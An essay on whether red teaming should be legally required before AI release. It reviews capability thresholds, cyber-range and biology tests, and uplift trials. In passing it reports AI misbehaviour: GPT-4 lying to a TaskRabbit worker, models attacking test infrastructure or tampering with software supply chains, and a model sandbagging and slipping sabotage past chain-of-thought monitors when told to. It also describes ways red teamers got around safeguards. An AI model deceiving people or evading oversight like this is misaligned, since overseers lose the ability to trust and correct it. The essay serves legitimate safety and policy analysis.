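# Are current AI systems close enough to dangerous capability that red teaming must be required before release?

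## The argument for testing before release, and its terms

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs act as adversaries and try to make a system do harm. The practice began in the military, where one group would play the enemy against its own side's plans. It then spread to cybersecurity, where hired attackers break into a company's network so it can fix the weak points before a real intruder finds them. AI developers took it up in the early 2020s. OpenAI has brought in outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*). A 2023 US executive order defined red teaming broadly, to include the search for discriminatory outputs and unexpected behavior as well as for misuse.

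The dispute over mandatory testing is mostly about dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause or greatly assist large-scale harm, such as attacking well-defended networks or helping to make a biological weapon. Some people argue that AI systems are now so close to such abilities, or already have them, that the law should bar developers from releasing a system until skilled testers have tried to make it do harm. A rule that forbids release until a stated test or review is done or passed is called a release gate. Such gates are not yet the norm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped prepare, found in February 2026 that most management of AI risk was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law.

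### Two jobs under one name

One job of red teaming is to find out what a model can do. For this, testers want the model with as few restraints as possible. Ahmad and colleagues describe giving red teamers early versions without protections, so that the developer learns the underlying level of risk. They also note that these rough versions are harder to use and may not show everything the finished model can do.

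The other job is to find out whether the model's safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures, such as refusals, filters and limits on access, that are meant to stop users from reaching a model's dangerous abilities. Red teamers look for ways around them, and for this they need the version of the system that customers will use. Red teamers testing DALL-E found that "visual synonyms", harmless words for things that look like forbidden content, got past the safeguards against sexually explicit images. OpenAI strengthened those safeguards before it deployed the system.

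Testing a model's safeguards is easy to mix up with testing its capabilities, which often leads people to misread what a test has shown. If a model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, its safeguard has worked on that one request, but the refusal doesn't show whether the model could have given a correct explanation.

Red teaming also differs from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a score at the end. A red team can adapt its attacks to the system it is testing, which Bengio and colleagues consider the main advantage of the method. But results vary with who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model may use. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that AI red teaming has narrowed from an exercise in critical thinking to a search for flaws in single models, and that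 it neglects how models, users and their surroundings interact. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues more specifically that exercises usually stop once harmful text appears, without testing whether a person could do anything with it. They therefore don't measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with other tools. Measuring it requires trials with people.

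### Thresholds, elicitation and the forms of release

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator demands stronger protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives a typical threshold, which a model reaches when it can significantly help people with basic scientific or technical training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated documents with commitments of this general type in 2025, but the documents differ in the risks they cover, how they define thresholds and what a company must do when a model reaches one.

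A threshold is a written definition, and no instrument directly measures whether a model has crossed it. The difficult cases are near-threshold systems, meaning those that testers cannot confidently place below the threshold.

Much of the difficulty in testing lies in elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do. This involves writing better prompts, giving the model tools such as a web browser, and fine-tuning it, which is further training on examples of the task. Without enough of this work, a tester can easily mistake a capable model for a weak one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists elicitation among the common features of developers' policies. Even after a thorough test, other people will keep finding ways to improve the model's performance. METR (2024) therefore proposed a safety margin, under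 which testers should assume that the model will later do somewhat better than it did for them, whether because the developer keeps improving it or because thieves steal it and do the same. METR ran preliminary experiments with agents built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to estimate roughly how large the margin should be.

Developers can release a model in several ways. In a staged release, a developer gives the model to progressively larger groups and can stop if something goes wrong. A developer that offers a model only through its own online service also keeps some control, because it can watch how people use the model, close accounts and change the safeguards quickly. It gives up that control when it publishes an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, so that anyone can run or alter it. Hosting sites can take the files down, but people keep the copies they have already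 saved, and Bengio and colleagues report that users can strip out the safeguards far more easily than with a closed model. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because the developer cannot correct every copy later.

Developers may also use a model themselves before, or without, releasing it publicly, which is known as internal deployment. Staff may give a new model access to code, computers and confidential research months before any customer sees it, and the model's parameters are worth stealing as soon as they exist. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It presents earlier testing, with better forecasts and stronger internal monitoring, as a better use of effort than more tests just before release.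 METR tests models itself and supports the practice, but its criticism does mean that a test required only before release may come too late for some of the dangers.

### The tests of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023

ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that later became METR, did much to shape the current case for testing. On 17 March 2023, three days after OpenAI released GPT-4, ARC Evals published a post on its evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude. The team judged that these models were not capable enough to be dangerous in the way it had looked for, but that this could change quickly.

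The team had looked for autonomous replication, meaning the ability of a model to earn money, rent computers, copy itself onto them and recover when a plan failed. The team's leader, Beth Barnes, explained the method that June in an interview, *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023). The testers set the model a task, watched where it failed, and asked whether it would have succeeded with slightly better tools. If so, they supplied the tools and tried again. They had no good web browser for GPT-4, so a person acted as the browser and carried out the model's commands. They could not fine-tune the model either, so people sometimes chose the best of several answers or corrected particular kinds of mistake. In one episode the model hired a worker through the odd-jobs service TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4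 claimed to have a vision impairment.

That story spread widely, but the fuller results were less alarming. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, ran four agents on twelve tasks, all of which they thought easier than real replication. One of the agents used a pre-release version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had given to outside red teamers. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. On one of the hardest, an agent had to obtain a Harvard student's password with a deceptive email (the student had agreed to take part). It made a sensible plan, but then researched a different person with the same name and based the email on that person's details. The model also refused ten times during the attempt, and each time the human overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence of agreement, because the aim was to test ability rather than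 willingness.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were "far from capable" of replicating on their own, but that their tests were "not adequate to rule out" that agents in the near future, such as a next generation trained with a hundred times the effective computing power, would manage it. They also thought that fine-tuning might make even the existing models substantially better.

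Barnes thought developers could presume that models up to GPT-4 were too weak to be dangerous, but that someone had to produce evidence about models beyond it. Once a model became significantly more capable than GPT-4, evaluators needed to check closely whether it met the threshold, and developers should scale up only in fairly small steps, with a check at each. Barnes wanted that evidence before a developer built a much larger model, not only before it released one, because internal deployment "could be almost as risky as deployment to everyone."

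### From ruling the danger out to failing to rule it out

For roughly two years, the usual argument that a model was safe was that it was too weak to be dangerous. A model that could not pass a biology quiz, the reasoning went, could hardly help anyone build a weapon. By early 2025 this argument was becoming harder to make. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives the example of Lab-Bench, a set of biology tests released in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview was scoring 75% on its questions about correcting errors in laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, predicted that arguments based on a model's inability would fail within a year.

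When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not tell whether the model had crossed its threshold for weapons capability. Its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been far enough below the threshold for the company's ordinary protections. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the tasks used as proxies for weapons work, including tasks on acquiring viruses, and some of the outside red teamers told Anthropic that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but said that it "could not rule out the need" for stronger protections, known as ASL-3, and applied them as a precaution while it continued to study the model. It did rule out the need for the next level up.

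The argument depends on who carries the burden of proof. Anthropic's policy requires the company to apply the stronger protections if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. In Anthropic's experience, a model close to the threshold takes longer to judge than one far below it, so uncertainty grows as models improve. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said of an attempt to synthesize something like COVID or a more dangerous flu that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible."

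Red teaming's second job, testing safeguards, became more important because the first could not give a clear answer. Lawrence Chan of METR had told Transformer in advance that the claim "the AI cannot do dangerous things" would become "the AI cannot do dangerous things given we're looking at it super hard." Anthropic added classifiers, programs that scan the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of material on biological weapons. It then paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably defeat such protections across many requests. They and other red teamers found a small number that might have worked, and Anthropic says it found effective fixes.

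Other companies did much the same. Bengio and colleagues record that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards, after tests could not exclude that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. That uncertainty reflects the limits of the tests as much as the abilities of the models, and an October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called the evidence on biological risk limited and contested. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 despite the doubt. It ​set the threshold, arranged the tests and judged the results itself, and no law of the kind now under debate required it to do any of this. Supporters of mandatory testing can cite the episode as a sign that dangerous capability is close, while opponents can reply that it shows developers acting without being forced.

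### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument for a legal requirement has four premises and a conclusion.

1. *The system may be near a capability threshold.* The word "may" matters, because the argument does not need proof that a model is dangerous, only an honest failure to show that it is not. Laboratory tests of current models bear on this premise, and so do trials that measure uplift and experts' forecasts of biological harm.

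2. *Harm after release may be large or irreversible.* Open weights are the clearest case. The relevant evidence is the record of incidents, both accidents during tests and misuse by customers and criminals afterwards.

3. *Testing can detect the danger.* Statistics can show how much a clean result from a limited number of attempts is worth. Experiments on the tests themselves show whether models perform below their ability or behave differently when they recognize a test, which is known as evaluation awareness.

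4. *Developers will test too little if left alone.* Bengio and colleagues give the economic reason: much of the harm would fall on third parties, while a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Experience with releases that developers or governments have held back is the best check on whether companies really behave this way.

5. *Therefore the law should require red teaming before release.* Existing laws show what legislators have managed to require so far, and the bills now before them show what a true release gate would look like.

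The first and third premises are in slight tension. A near-threshold system is by definition one that testing has not shown to be either safe or dangerous, so the closer a model fits the first premise, the less likely a test is to give a plain yes or no. A law would therefore have to say what happens when the results are inconclusive. In 2025 Anthropic chose to release the model with stronger safeguards, but a legislator could instead choose to delay release or limit access to a few vetted users. The conclusion also depends on a legal duty working better than alternatives such as making developers pay for the harm their models do, and the premises give no reason to think it would.

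Opponents raise two main objections. The first is that expert red teaming is slow and expensive. Every week of delay keeps a useful product from people who would benefit from it, and a burden that a giant company can absorb may stop a small one or a university group altogether. A law written early may also lock in methods that turn out not to work. The second objection is that passing a test can create unfounded confidence in a system's safety. Red teams miss things, especially with little time or limited access to the model, and some models can now tell a test from ordinary use. On this view, a certificate from a weak test is worse than none, because customers, officials and the developer itself may rely on it and become less careful.

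## Laboratory tests of what current models can do

How close the strongest models are to a capability threshold depends heavily on the field. In cyberattack, OpenAI says its best models have passed the highest threshold it sets, and a government laboratory has found evidence that supports this. In biology, developers treat their models as having passed a lower threshold but not a higher one, based on tests that are hard to interpret. Loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot stop it in time, is the least settled because evaluators are still working out what to measure.

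### Attacking a weak network

Tests of hacking ability used to consist mostly of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. A real attack takes dozens of steps across many machines, so the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government's AI testing body, builds cyber ranges to test models more realistically. UK AISI describes these as simulated networks of computers, services and weaknesses, which a model must work through by itself after it first gains access.

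In April 2026, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was giving only to selected organizations because of its hacking skill. One test used a cyber range called The Last Ones, which had 32 steps, from a first look around the network to taking it over. The institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025.

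The Last Ones, UK AISI's test network, was an easy target. The institute had left a weak route for attackers to find, nobody was defending the network, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access. It could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

The range soon became less of a challenge for new models. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported in May 2026 that a newer version of the model had doubled the April success rate. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that the April version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones as often as the first Mythos Preview had. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber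 attack tests*, the institute's explanation is that hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer may build a hacking tool without meaning to, and will find out only by testing.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a large and real jump in Mythos Preview's ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks, called exploits. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development and well past GPT-5.5. Many people had suspected Anthropic of exaggerating, pointing out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed when OpenAI launched it. Epoch AI could not tell whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. Reports of new flaws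 had risen sharply under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for securing important software, but spending on the search had surged too, so the rise might reflect the extra spending more than the model's skill.

The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence about GPT-5.5's ability, because it depends just as much on the safeguards around the model and on whether criminals had learned to use it. If GPT-5.5 did match Mythos Preview on the institute's range, two companies had such a model within weeks of each other, which is not reassuring.

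### Attacking a hardened network

UK AISI built its next range, Zero Energy, to be hard to break into and did not deliberately include a way in. It simulates the network of a made-up company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists protections including encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators, and software on each machine that looks for attacks. The network had three separately managed parts, for corporate business, administration and research.

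Each model started on a computer connected to the network, with no login details. It had to recover the password hash (the scrambled form of the password that Windows stores) of the main administrator account in the research part of the network, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. The institute gave it this goal and no other guidance, and counted a run as a success only if the model reached the goal.

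UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both models reached the goal in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July, never reached it.

| Range | Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | not given | not given |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (May version) | 6 of 10 | not given | not given |
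| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

(GPT-6 Astra began a twelfth run, which an unrelated fault cut short.)

Several headlines gave five hours and $50, but those figures come from GPT-6.2 Astra's single best run. Others compared the five hours with the five months it took to build the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that this compares building a test with passing it, and leaves open how long human attackers would take. A typical run cost $168, which would deter almost no one who had the model without its safeguards.

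How the models got in surprised UK AISI more than how quickly they did it. The models formed hypotheses about the services they were attacking, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems. The institute had never seen this on its ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer."

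The simulation differed from real conditions in several ways. UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do. The network's automatic protections worked, but no human or AI security team was watching for or responding to intruders. The institute had also turned off a Windows protection for stored passwords because it ran badly in the simulation, and had not installed the latest security updates. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, so an attacker had fewer ways in but also less to search.

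A mistake in the router's configuration let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones, so they started roughly where an attacker who already had a foothold would be. The next version of the range will test starting from outside and starting with a foothold separately.

Even with these limits, luck cannot explain the result, because two models succeeded in all 23 completed runs on a network where their predecessor always failed. It is unclear how far the result carries over to a guarded network. A real security team might have caught the models in the first hour or never noticed them, and the test provides no evidence either way. Other omissions may have made the models look weaker than they are. The institute thinks larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance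 could all improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling." GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

Models are improving so quickly that a law naming a particular test as the bar for release could be out of date before it took effect. UK AISI estimates the length of cyber task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its estimate of every eight months the previous November. The Zero Energy test was solved the first time it was used.

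### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI sets its own capability thresholds for three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each field has a High threshold and a Critical one above it. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends which safeguards are enough, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

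A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of all levels of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and by September 1 it had decided that the model was. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks for working exploits of known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. GPT-6 Astra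 did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test as well, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI then had experts direct the model to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser, it built an attack that escaped the protective "sandbox" and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. For the operating system, it combined several new flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

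That is strong evidence of skill, though it falls somewhat short of "many" critical systems. An outside test points the same way. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a company that tests AI models for security risks, used a suite called FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top class, labeled Elite. (GPT-6 Astra did worse on the medium challenges, at 30%, than on the hard ones, so the labels are a rough guide at best.)

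The condition about attacking a hardened target from start to finish has better support, because Zero Energy tested almost exactly that. UK AISI says its results back OpenAI's rating. It is debatable whether a network without active defenders counts as hardened, but OpenAI's definition doesn't require them. The rating is therefore justified under that definition. Many readers will take it to mean that the model could break into a well-guarded company, which remains untested.

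The company also had little reason to exaggerate, because a Critical rating brought it extra work and delay. A government laboratory reached a similar view with its own test, which makes it less likely that the rating was marketing.

### Biology: two thresholds and a stack of exams

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for existing weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. Claude Opus 4 may have crossed the lower threshold in 2025. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached it. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that the company's tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

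OpenAI's scale works similarly. A model rates High if it can enable a novice to make a known threat, and Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a dangerous new one or can do the whole job itself with laboratory equipment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company placed both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and the cheaper Sol, at High in this field.

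Two leading developers have reached nearly the same conclusion. The tests behind these ratings differ greatly from a cyber range, where a model can carry out the attack itself, at least in a simulation. No company can test a model by letting it culture a pathogen, so most tests measure the knowledge that such work would need.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, examined what eight developers had published. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg looked closely at three of these sets.

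- The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark asks multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, many of which resemble a science quiz.
- The LAB-Bench questions about faulty laboratory instructions start from published protocols. An attacker could simply look up the correct version, so Ho and Berg wonder what the test really measures.
- The Virology Capabilities Test asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong, often with photographs, and its writers chose questions whose answers are not on the internet. Expert virologists with internet access score 22.1% on average in their own specialties. Ho and Berg consider this test much more informative than the other two.

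By mid-2025, models scored near the maximum on nearly all such tests except the Virology Capabilities Test, where they already beat the experts. A test is called saturated when every new model scores near the maximum. It can't rank the models or show whether the newest is slightly or vastly more dangerous than the last. Ho and Berg accept a low score as good evidence that a model adds little risk. But saturated tests give new models only high scores, which Ho and Berg consider ambiguous because the tests leave out most of what makes the work difficult.

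Skeptics stress that the tests leave out two obstacles. A written exam doesn't test the hands-on skill that laboratory work depends on, which people learn by practice and cannot easily put into words. Making a virus also takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire without attracting notice. Ho and Berg take both points seriously but don't think they settle the matter. They cite virologists who treat hands-on skill as one obstacle among several, and they note that some practical know-how can be written down (the virology test draws on it) and that many people already have access to laboratories.

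Outsiders cannot judge much of the other evidence. In one trial, Anthropic had people plan how to acquire a bioweapon, with or without help from Claude Opus 4, and said that a fivefold improvement would signal significant extra risk. But people using only the internet scored 25%, and five times that is 125%. Anthropic's published account did not say whether scores could exceed 100%, and Ho and Berg see no way that disclosing this would have helped a terrorist. They also note that developers have an incentive to test too little or report scores that are too low, because a worrying score means more safeguards and more friction. They would put more trust in outside testers such as UK AISI and CAISI, the US government's AI testing body.

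They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to build bioweapons, but that Anthropic was still largely right to apply stronger protections because the tests could not rule out the danger either.

The tests have changed since. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model aimed at life-science research, still includes question sets descended from the older ones: an open-ended version of the LAB-Bench protocol questions, and virology troubleshooting questions that may have more than one right answer. But it also includes other types of tasks, such as predicting whether an altered viral shell will package its contents, and a screen concerning how coronaviruses enter human cells. These tasks come closer to measuring whether a model can help an expert make something new, which is the ability the higher thresholds concern. OpenAI's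 *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) likewise has separate groups of tests for High and for Critical biology.

None of this replaces a study of what people can do with a model in a real laboratory. Ho and Berg proposed running such studies perhaps every six months, because they would be too slow and expensive to run for every release. Researchers have since carried out a trial with novices. Such studies may still overstate the danger because participants are given equipment that an attacker would have to find, or understate it because volunteers give up sooner than a determined attacker would.

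### Loss of control and automated AI research

By 2026 METR, whose team had tested GPT-4 for autonomous replication, was best known for a more general measure. METR gives models software tasks, pays human programmers to do the same tasks, and estimates the task length, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds about half the time. The idea is that a model must be able to work alone for a long time before it can run a research project or cause serious trouble unsupervised.

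Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate of the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people, rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 to three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, which take people about 30 hours, and METR had too few longer ones to show where it would fail. Joel Becker of METR said that adding or removing one task could move the estimate to 8 hours or 20.

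Fixing this with longer tasks would be expensive and difficult. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and few experienced programmers have a free month. The tasks are also self-contained and easy to mark, whereas real projects involve other people and changing goals. The estimate is therefore too imprecise to serve as a legal threshold, because an evaluator could move a model across the line by swapping a few tasks.

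Partly for this reason, perhaps, METR no longer relies on ability tests alone. It ran risk assessment exercises with developers in February and March 2026 and again from August to October, and it now recommends that assessments of loss of control address three matters:

- *Alignment.* What a developer's record of internal incidents shows about how its models behave, and whether training may have suppressed the signs of something worse.
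- *Control.* Whether AI agents working inside the company could get away with serious harm without anyone catching them.
- *Acceleration.* How much automated research is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company.

METR says the public still needs more evidence on all of these questions. Each concerns internal deployment, so METR needs the company's cooperation to answer them. It takes no payment for this work, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI provide access and computing credit. METR worked with the developers on its recent reports on individual models, which covered GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Its published list has no separate report on either Astra model.

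OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra has reached High for AI self-improvement, while GPT-6.2 Sol has not. The 2025 version of its framework defines High as an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. A model at the Critical level could carry out AI research fully automatically, or speed up progress several times over for months. Because High is defined by productivity, a company with its own records can judge it better than an outside tester, who could more easily check whether a model recovered a password hash.

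OpenAI's alignment results for GPT-6 Astra look good. OpenAI tested whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving a hacking task, using the hardest tasks from an exercise in which agents had compromised a third party's systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack it in 56% of these tests, and GPT-6 Astra never tried. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra also drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol.

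UK AISI, however, reported on September 28 that in its simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity (tampering with software that other people will use) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true, because a developer that trains a model to respect boundaries will test the boundaries it has thought of, and an outsider may think of others. The disagreement is a good reason to have someone other than the developer test models, and to avoid treating a single alignment score as a property of the model.

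Developers rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts, but this check is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes there, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes got sabotage past them. OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding coded messages in innocent-looking text. These were tests of what the model could do on request, and they don't show that it would choose to do so. They still weaken the evidence from other tests, because the chain of thought has been evaluators' main way to tell whether a model is hiding its ability or has noticed that it is being tested.

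### Near the threshold, or past it

Some current models are already dangerously capable at cyberattack. OpenAI has rated three models Critical since September, and the best outside evidence supports that rating for the two that UK AISI tested. It is still unclear whether safeguards can keep this ability from people who would misuse it, and the Zero Energy test could not address that because it was run with safeguards off. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on further filters and account monitoring to catch the requests that the model does not refuse. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and reserved a more permissive version for approved security workers. Showing again that the model can hack would add little to what is known, so a red team would be more useful if it spent its time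 attacking these safeguards, where it might find weaknesses to fix.

Even so, the timing was tight. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute ran its tests from November 10 to 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17, four days after the tests ended, and UK AISI published the result on December 1, two weeks after the release.

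Safeguards of this kind also protect only hosted models. In early 2026, UK AISI found that open-weight models trailed the leading models in hacking by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, though it warned that this might not hold for the jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the gap stays near that size, an open-weight model with the skills of GPT-6 Astra could appear during 2027. These safeguards would not cover that model, so its danger would again depend on what it is able to do.

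In biology, developers act as if their models had crossed the lower threshold, but nobody has demonstrated this, so "near-threshold" is still the accurate description. Better exams are unlikely to change that, because the remaining doubt is about hands-on work, which exams leave out. In practice, the companies now focus on safeguards for the lower threshold, while the question for the higher one is still whether models are capable enough to cross it. Anthropic places Mythos 5.2 below the higher threshold, and OpenAI's High rating implies the same for its own models, but outsiders have little evidence for checking either judgment.

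For loss of control, "near the threshold" has little settled meaning. OpenAI has a threshold for self-improvement, and one of its models has crossed the first part of it. No comparable threshold exists for whether a model would act against its developer without being caught. A model past every ability threshold might still be safe if its developer could reliably see what it was doing. The safeguard against loss of control is therefore monitoring the model itself, and the developer's staff need it from the day they start using the model.

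## Trials with people and expert forecasts of biological harm

A model's score on a virology exam describes only the model. Uplift is how much better a person does with the model than with a search engine and some textbooks. A high score can overstate uplift, because novices may ask poor questions, believe wrong answers or ignore right ones, and so achieve less than the model could. It can also understate uplift, because a determined novice who spends weeks with several models, comparing their answers, may get more out of them than a single exam question does.

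A randomized trial directly measures how much a model helps people with a task. Researchers divide people into two groups at random, set both the same task with the same ordinary tools, and give one group the model as well. Random assignment makes the groups unlikely to differ much in talent or background, so a large gap in their results probably comes from the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a framework by four researchers at MIT, expresses the gap as the ratio of performance with the model to performance without it. A ratio of 1 means the model adds nothing. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which the framework treats as a sign that the model has given people an ability they lacked.

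The framework also calls for a third condition, in which the model does the task alone, to show whether the person contributed anything. Red teaming tends to end once harmful text appears and usually has no such comparisons, so even an alarming transcript doesn't show how much the model added beyond what a web search would have provided. The framework's review of earlier uplift studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also found weaknesses, including samples that were too small, missing control groups and inconsistent scoring.

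### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots. The 153 participants had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Most of the researchers worked at Active Site, a nonprofit that tests how AI affects biology. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up, provided part of the funding.

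All participants could use the internet, and 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the developers' safety classifiers turned off. For the other 76, the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including AI summaries in search results. Everyone took a four-hour course on using models before being randomly assigned to a group.

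The tasks modeled reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of the five formed the core:

- keeping human cells alive and multiplying through three rounds of growth
- assembling two plasmids, which are small rings of DNA, from supplied fragments
- getting cells to produce a virus that does not cause disease.

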